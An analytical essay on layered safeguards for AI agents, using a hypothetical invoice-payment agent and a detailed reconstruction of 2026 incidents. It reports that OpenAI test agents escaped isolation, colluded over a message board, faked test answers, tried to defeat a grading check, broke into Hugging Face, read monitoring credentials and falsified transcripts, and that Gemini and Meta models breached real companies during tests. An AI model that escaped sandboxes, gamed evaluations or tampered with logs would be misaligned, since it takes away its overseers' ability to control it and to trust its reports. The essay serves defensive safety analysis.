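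*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the two best models on the market may therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

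These figures don't measure how often two models fail together, because they cover only the questions that both got wrong. When the decision is simply whether to pay an invoice, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't apply. Multiple-choice questions may also contain one especially tempting wrong answer.

In a second test, closer to what a monitor does, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of the others. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. In some cases it inflated scores especially for models from its own company. If the invoice agent's monitor runs on a related model, it may overlook the errors the agent is most likely to make.

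In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, the classifier and the human testers missed the same 110 dangerous commands, compared with about 100 expected if their failures were independent. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. The difference is only about ten commands, but mainly because the testers caught so few.

### Seven ways to train a safe model

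Developers also combine several techniques for training or designing a model to behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and Mai ask whether these techniques would fail together. They point out that if ten techniques each fail 1 time in 10, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if their failures always coincided.

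They compare seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Cost: developers won't accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- Jumps: models become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- Deception: a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Collusion: several models work together against the people overseeing them.
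- Spread: training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging: evaluating an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions under which it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly | Jumps, deception, spread, judging, generalisation |
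| Learning from AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | Jumps, collusion, spread, judging, generalisation, perhaps cost |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker models, and developers train a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation, perhaps deception and collusion |
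| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that go with, say, dishonesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals | Cost, perhaps jumps and collusion |

The first three techniques fit easily into how companies now train models, but they share five weaknesses, so stacking them adds much less protection than three independent layers would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

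They also single out Scientist AI and iterated amplification as having the fewest weaknesses. This is doubtful for iterated amplification, because the paper's text says the technique may be prone to deception and collusion, while its summary table shows the opposite. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses and representation engineering has only two.

The number of shared conditions is a rough guide. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the comparison shows which cases are hard for each technique, but not how common those cases are or how often the technique fails on them. Two techniques that share five very rare conditions could be a better pair than two that share one common condition. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and it contains no measurements.

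Dung and Mai also cover only training and design. They set aside monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, so their results don't show whether limits in code, procedures and logs fail together. They consider the measures they left out promising because those measures work differently. This seems right for some of the conditions, such as deception, since a payment interface refuses an unlisted account whether or not the agent is deceiving anyone. But collusion could defeat a log that another model reads, and a sudden jump in ability could help an agent find a flaw in its limits, as OpenAI's models did in July. Cost threatens all four kinds of safeguard, because someone has to pay for each.

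### Finding what the layers share

Sorting safeguards by how they fail makes some shared causes of failure less likely, since a flaw in the interface doesn't make an employee careless. But different kinds of safeguards can still rely on the same people, machines and suppliers. The invoice company can look for these overlaps by listing everything each layer needs to work, including data, passwords, software and staff, and checking whether anything appears under more than one layer.

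An administrator who manages the payment interface, the employees' logins and the log could add a payee, approve the payment under a colleague's name and delete the log entry. Anyone who steals the administrator's password could do the same. The company can divide these powers between two people, and a fingerprint of the log held by the auditor would at least reveal the deletion.

The interface, the log and the cancel button may all run in one cloud account. An outage there is harmless if it also stops payments, but dangerous if the bank already has the day's orders and will carry them out when the 24 hours end, because nobody can then read the log or use the button. Cancelling by telephone would avoid this, provided the bank's number isn't stored in the same account.

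The same language model may run the agent, write the summary that an employee reads before approving a payment, and search the log for anything unusual. A forged invoice that misleads the model in one of these roles may then mislead it in all three, and the employee's approval depends on the model too. Showing the employee the original invoice would be an easy way to remove part of this dependence.

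People with the power to make exceptions are easier to overlook because they don't appear in any diagram of the software. The finance director can grant exceptions to most of the company's procedures, so a fraudster who can imitate her convincingly by email needs to fool only one person.

### One contractor and several laboratories

A common cause can also lie outside the company. Irregular, the security firm that provided Anthropic's misconfigured test environment, also worked for other developers.

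In early August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test and that the model had then broken into a third party's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests at Irregular in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Irregular was also involved in incidents that OpenAI had disclosed. Irregular said that the Gemini case involved the same testing issue that had affected other laboratories, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

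The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April. Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July and has fixed the known problems on its side, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. For up to three months, several of the world's best-funded AI companies were relying on isolation that wasn't there. A manager at one of them who felt reassured because the others used the same firm without trouble would have been counting one source of evidence several times.

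None of the laboratories relied on another for protection, so sharing a contractor didn't remove a layer of protection the way sharing an administrator might. It could even have been safer. Suppose three laboratories each build their own test environment, each with a 2 per cent chance of an open connection. There is almost a 6 per cent chance that at least one leaks, but hardly any chance that all three do. If a specialist builds one environment for all three, with only a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong, a leak is less likely but would affect every laboratory. Sharing is worse mainly where simultaneous leaks would combine to cause a harm that separate ones would not, or where one laboratory's tests are supposed to confirm another's.

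At Anthropic, however, layers did fail together. The company thought it was safe to leave out the other safeguards because it trusted the isolation, so a single mistaken belief disabled them all. It isn't clear whether Meta had also left safeguards out. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta about its containment, its real-time anomaly detection, and how it authorises weaker guardrails during tests.

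The only layer left was the models' own restraint. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real, and that it did no harm. Anthropic's models were less consistent. Restraint was therefore not a reliable layer, but it was useful because it doesn't depend on how a contractor sets up a network.

### One company that owns every layer

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that all current approaches to governing AI depend on the company that provides the model. The company runs its internal safeguards on its own computers and under its own authority, and outside regulators learn about the system mainly from the company's reports. Sawaf also argues that this dependence becomes less reliable as threats become more severe. In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to pause training their most powerful systems for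 six months, and none did.

In Sawaf's main example, which comes from a single press report, OpenAI's safety staff warned about a plan to allow adult content for users who had passed an age check, and the company went ahead anyway. The people who could object worked for the same company as the people who could overrule them. Even if such a company has a dozen technically separate safeguards, its managers can weaken all of them in one meeting.

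Sawaf goes further and claims that self-governance isn't governance at all, just as a football team officiating its own match isn't refereeing. This is too strong as a claim about safety. A payee list stops a fraudster regardless of who owns it, and OpenAI followed its own rules when it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra. Common ownership defeats the layers only when the owner has a reason to weaken them. The invoice company loses its own money in a fraud, so it has a strong reason to keep those layers working. If customer data leaks, much of the loss falls on the customers, and the company may be tempted to save on all its protections against leaks at once. Having one owner is therefore a more serious common cause of failure in the protections against leaks than in those against fraud.

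Sawaf also proposes a test that a governance framework passes only if it holds against every threat, from a harmful answer to a single user to an AI system that takes drastic action on its own. This is a reasonable test of the whole set of layers, but it makes little sense for a single layer, since people combine layers because each has gaps. If every layer needs the provider's consent, they all fail together when the provider withdraws it.

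As a remedy, Sawaf suggests a separate layer that judges the system's behaviour while it runs. This layer would be connected to the system but outside the provider's control, and outside authorities could inspect its decisions. The connection is the hard part. The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November have access because OpenAI agreed to it, so their work depends on the company's cooperation. An outside layer would avoid the common cause of failure only if a law or binding contract prevented the provider from disconnecting it.

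The invoice company already deals with one organisation it doesn't control, its bank. If the bank checks transfers for fraud on its own authority, no manager at the company can switch those checks off to save time. If the bank also compares the name on each payment with the name of the account holder, it could catch the falsified supplier record that defeats all three of the company's layers.

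## When another layer adds nothing or does harm

If the bank starts comparing names, the employee who approves payments above 1,000 euros will probably hear about it. She may then spend less time on each invoice because she expects the bank to catch what she misses. That would weaken her check, but the argument for adding a layer relies on the existing ones staying as strong as they were.

### More guards, less security

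After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. The design researcher Don Norman sums up Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

Another layer can add nothing or do harm for three reasons. First, the layers may share a cause of failure. A DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines for redundancy, but they all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and one accident there destroyed them all. Second, people may shirk, checking less carefully when they know others are checking too. Third, people may overcompensate, taking greater risks because they feel well protected.

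Shirking can cancel out the benefit of an extra layer. Suppose one reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad payments. The company adds a second reviewer, both of them relax, and each now catches only 65 per cent. If their misses are independent, about 12 per cent of bad payments (0.35 × 0.35) get past both. Together they catch 88 per cent, so the company pays two salaries to catch slightly less than one reviewer did before. To do better than the single reviewer, each would have to catch more than about 68 per cent, or a higher share if they tend to miss the same bad payments.

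It is hard to say how often people slacken this much. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but one crash can't show that ten reviewers would have found the mistake. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But those results depend on the simulation's assumptions about guards, which may not match how real guards behave. Sagan's argument establishes that adding guards can backfire, so it makes sense to consider how many to use, but a site with two guards may still gain a lot from a third.

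Overcompensation is easier to miss because it looks like a business decision. Suppose a new layer cuts the chance that a fraudulent invoice succeeds from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent. The managers feel safe and raise the agent's payment limit from 5,000 to 15,000 euros. A fraudster who always asks for the maximum used to gain 60 euros per invoice on average, and now gains 90. The higher limit may still be worth it if it saves the staff enough work, but the company should at least know that it has given up the extra safety for convenience.

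### Faults that other layers hide

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied industrial accidents, described how damage can build up slowly in a system with several defences. Breaking one has no visible effect because the others still prevent an accident, so nobody knows to repair it. The accident happens when enough of the others have broken as well.

Suppose a software update disables the company's payee check in March. Twelve fraudulent invoices arrive each year, all above 1,000 euros. If the check were the only layer, the next fraud would succeed within about a month, and the missing money would reveal the fault. But the employee still stops 80 per cent of the frauds, and the log and the hold stop 63 per cent of the rest. About 7 per cent get through, or less than one a year. On average, more than 13 months will pass before a loss reveals that the check is broken, and during that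 time the company will wrongly believe that all three layers work.

The employee is still worth keeping because she prevents most of the losses, but the company should treat every fraud she stops as a failure of the layer before her. If she reports the first fake invoice that reaches her from an unlisted account, the company finds the broken check about as quickly as it would have with a single layer, and without losing the money. If she only clicks "reject", the company doesn't learn that the check is broken.

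### What false alarms cost

Wrongful refusals also accumulate as layers are added. If each of ten layers independently blocks 2 per cent of genuine invoices, together they block 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A company with 10,000 genuine invoices a year would have to sort out roughly 1,800 refusals, compared with 200 with one layer.

Independence between layers is a disadvantage when they wrongly block genuine invoices. If all ten layers blocked the same 2 per cent, the total would still be 2 per cent. Layers that work differently are better at catching what the others miss, but they may also block different genuine invoices, increasing the total.

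Norman adds a fourth mechanism to Sagan's three, which is that people get around a safeguard that stops them from working. Koch and Lampson also warn about this. Norman notes that the most dedicated workers do it, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. A clerk who has to release seven genuine invoices every working day will look for a way around the checks, and she will probably switch off whichever is easiest to switch off, whether or not it is the least useful.

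Each new layer has less left to catch. The table uses a hypothetical case in which 12 fraudulent invoices arrive each year and each layer stops half of those that reach it.

| Layer | Frauds it stops per year | Genuine invoices it blocks per year | Genuine invoices blocked for each fraud stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 6 | 200 | 33 |
| 2nd | 3 | 196 | 65 |
| 5th | 0.4 | 184 | about 490 |
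| 10th | 0.01 | 167 | about 14,000 |

McCann writes in *The Two Boundaries* that each additional layer "costs more and catches less". He appeals to empirical observation but gives no data. In this example, the cost of each layer hardly changes, but the tenth layer is still not worth its cost because it catches too few frauds. The catch could fall faster in practice, because the frauds that get past nine layers are likely to be the best forgeries.

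One organisation's false alarms can even hinder another organisation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July, its staff first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used a freely available model on their own computers. Hugging Face says this is no argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

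### Making a layer show its worth

Measuring what each layer catches by itself is a remedy for shirking, hidden faults and useless layers. If the company plants fake invoices and counts each reviewer's misses separately, it will notice that someone's catch rate has dropped from 90 to 65 per cent. It can also hide one reviewer's verdict from the other until both have decided.

The tests have to bypass the other layers. A tenth layer behind nine others will hardly ever receive a fake, so a year without a catch is little evidence of whether it works. The company could set up a copy of the system, send 60 fakes straight to the tenth layer and count how many it catches. If it catches none, it probably catches fewer than 5 per cent of such cases, by the 3/n rule. Since it also blocks 167 invoices a year, the company should then remove it.

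This policy can go too far if the harm is rare and severe, because the 60 fakes include only the frauds that somebody thought of. A layer that adds almost no burden and might stop a disaster is worth keeping even if it has never caught anything in a test, but a layer that interrupts people every day needs better evidence.

### An opponent who chooses the cases

Multiplying failure rates also assumes that the cases don't change in response to the layers. If two independent layers each let through 1 in 100 fraudulent invoices, about 1 in 10,000 will get past both, provided the fraudsters don't tailor their invoices to the checks.

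A patient fraudster needs fewer attempts if he can tell which layer refused him. He changes his invoice until it passes one layer, which takes about 100 attempts on average. He then keeps whatever worked and changes the rest until the invoice passes the other layer, which takes about 100 more. He needs roughly 200 attempts instead of 10,000 (100 × 100). A third layer of the same quality would add another 100 attempts instead of multiplying the total by 100.

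The calculation assumes that the fraudster learns something from each refusal and that whatever gets him past one layer keeps working while he changes the rest. The company can reduce what he learns by sending the same uninformative refusal whichever layer rejected the invoice. It can also limit how many invoices an unknown sender may submit.

AI agents can also adapt, even when no fraudster is involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some completed their tasks this way and were rewarded, which made the behaviour more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so failure rates measured in tests may be too low.

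In July's incident, the agents adapted to a safeguard that apparently didn't exist. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, examined messages and transcripts from the days of the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and had to submit a hidden piece of text to show that they had solved each task. Within hours of starting to cooperate, they could produce that text without solving anything. But they believed that a second check of their transcripts would disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check. The agents still spent most of their effort trying to defeat it, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

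If the agents had believed there was only one check, they might have cheated and stopped there, which would still have given OpenAI false test results. But a new layer can lead the governed party to try something else, and that may do more harm than what the layer prevents.

### One strong layer or several weak ones

When extra layers add to an opponent's work rather than multiply it, there is good reason to build one strong, simple layer instead. Ten ordinary filters mostly just delay an opponent who has the skill to defeat one. A single layer is also easier to understand. Three layers form three pairs that might interfere with each other, and ten layers form 45.

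Every layer also adds software, passwords and administrators that an intruder can use. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own cloud systems, including credentials for the sensors of the security monitoring tool that was supposed to detect intruders.

McCann argues that adding filters and monitors can make the remaining risk small but never zero, whereas his boundary would remove it. This claim assumes that the boundary has no gaps and that the policy is correct. He accepts that layers without such a boundary are safe enough for many uses, but for payments, medical decisions and infrastructure, he wants the boundary as a foundation, with other layers on top.

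A second layer can also take money away from the first. Suppose every 10,000 euros spent on a layer halves its failure probability, however much the company has already spent. A single layer with 40,000 euros would fail 1 time in 16. Two independent layers with 20,000 euros each would fail 1 time in 4, and both together 1 time in 16, so the company gains nothing by splitting the money. Several layers are better if improving a single layer gets progressively harder, as it usually does after the obvious flaws are fixed. One layer is better if a second would be expensive to set up or would share many of the first one's failures.

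The main counterargument is that nobody knows of a strong layer without flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about. Spending more on the same kind of isolation might have revealed them in time, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. OpenAI concludes that organisations should never assume that any single control is fully robust.

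Different kinds of layer also take different abilities to get past. A fraudster has to find a flaw in a program or corrupt a record to get past the payee list, sound like the supplier to get past an employee with a telephone, and have an account in the supplier's name to get past the bank's comparison of names. Fewer people can do all three than can do any one of them.

Extra layers also make the company more likely to notice an attack before it succeeds. The patient fraudster needs 200 attempts, nearly all of which fail. If each refusal has a 1 per cent chance of making somebody investigate, the chance that all 200 go unnoticed is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With a single layer he would need 100 attempts, and the chance that they all go unnoticed would be about 37 per cent.

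The case for one strong layer is convincing when the alternative is a stack of similar filters. It is much weaker when the alternative is to back the strong layer with a different kind of layer, as McCann himself recommends. But failed attempts help only if somebody acts on the warnings they produce, and in OpenAI's case people received warnings and let the work continue.

### The Hugging Face incident, layer by layer

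The agents' attack on Hugging Face followed two months of smaller failures. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and all times are UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Reached the internet from training runs | Around this time an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and an improvised message board |
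| 26 June | Took control of a service in the research environment | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise on 5 July, shut the service down and repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off network access |
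| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI and Hugging Face established that their investigations were probably about the same incident |

The isolation was supposed to give each agent a usable computer while OpenAI controlled its network access. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI supplied them through an internal service so that the agents didn't have to contact public sites directly. This safeguard became the agents' main route to the internet. It was still safer than direct access, but it introduced a danger that a test with no package service would have avoided.

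The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the same service, and about 700 joined the attack. METR believes the service's developers hadn't designed it to keep users apart, so the isolation seems never to have been in place.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products to measure what the models could do. After the incident, it ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the records. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That is encouraging, although OpenAI already knew what the reviewer ought to find.

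The records were mostly intact. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its graders and monitors use, so METR and OpenAI may be describing different records.

Detection worked better before the attack than during it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access by late May, and that the board came up again after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the board meant. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and within about a day the agents had found another way out. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*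 (2026) stresses that OpenAI didn't learn its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week afterward.

On 19 July the alert came quickly enough to matter, but the response took more than five and a half hours. The agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Stopping the tests within two hours would have prevented that.

Hugging Face had its own layers, and some of them were slow too. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of its security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their severity as they should have. The attack took place mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after staff had cut off network access and about 58 hours after the first confirmed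 disclosure of internal data. METR notes that many agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, for reasons it doesn't know, so Hugging Face may have cut off an attack that was already shrinking. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

### Separate failures or a shared cause

OpenAI's report gives several causes. For security, it describes a combination of unexpected cooperation between agents, previously unknown flaws and indirect routes through the network. For the agents' behaviour, it points to persistent models, messages from other agents, and tasks that may have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

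Both isolation failures clearly had the same cause, because the package service let the agents reach each other and the internet. The classifiers, by contrast, were missing because OpenAI had chosen to run the test without them. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but people decided not to stop the test.

A mistaken belief may connect these failures, as one did at Anthropic, though no software does. OpenAI says its network controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. If the company was confident that the isolation would hold, that would explain why it allowed access to a shared service and felt safe without classifiers. The same confidence may have led the on-call staff to let the test continue, but OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons, so this remains a guess. METR can't settle the question either, because its work didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation, its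 planned repairs or the earlier incidents in training.

OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack. For its riskiest work it is adding two separate layers of network isolation, so that a failure in one doesn't open the other. This addresses the problem of the shared service, but it wouldn't help if one mistaken belief about the models led people to relax both layers at once. Hugging Face's layer didn't depend on what anyone at OpenAI believed, and Hugging Face staff were responding to the attack a week before OpenAI knew about it.

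The written reason for the decision of 27 June would show whether the staff had trusted the isolation, misread the alert or wanted the test results. The invoice company can easily keep this kind of evidence. Its software can require anyone who dismisses an alert to write a sentence explaining why, and an auditor can later check whether the same assumption keeps appearing.
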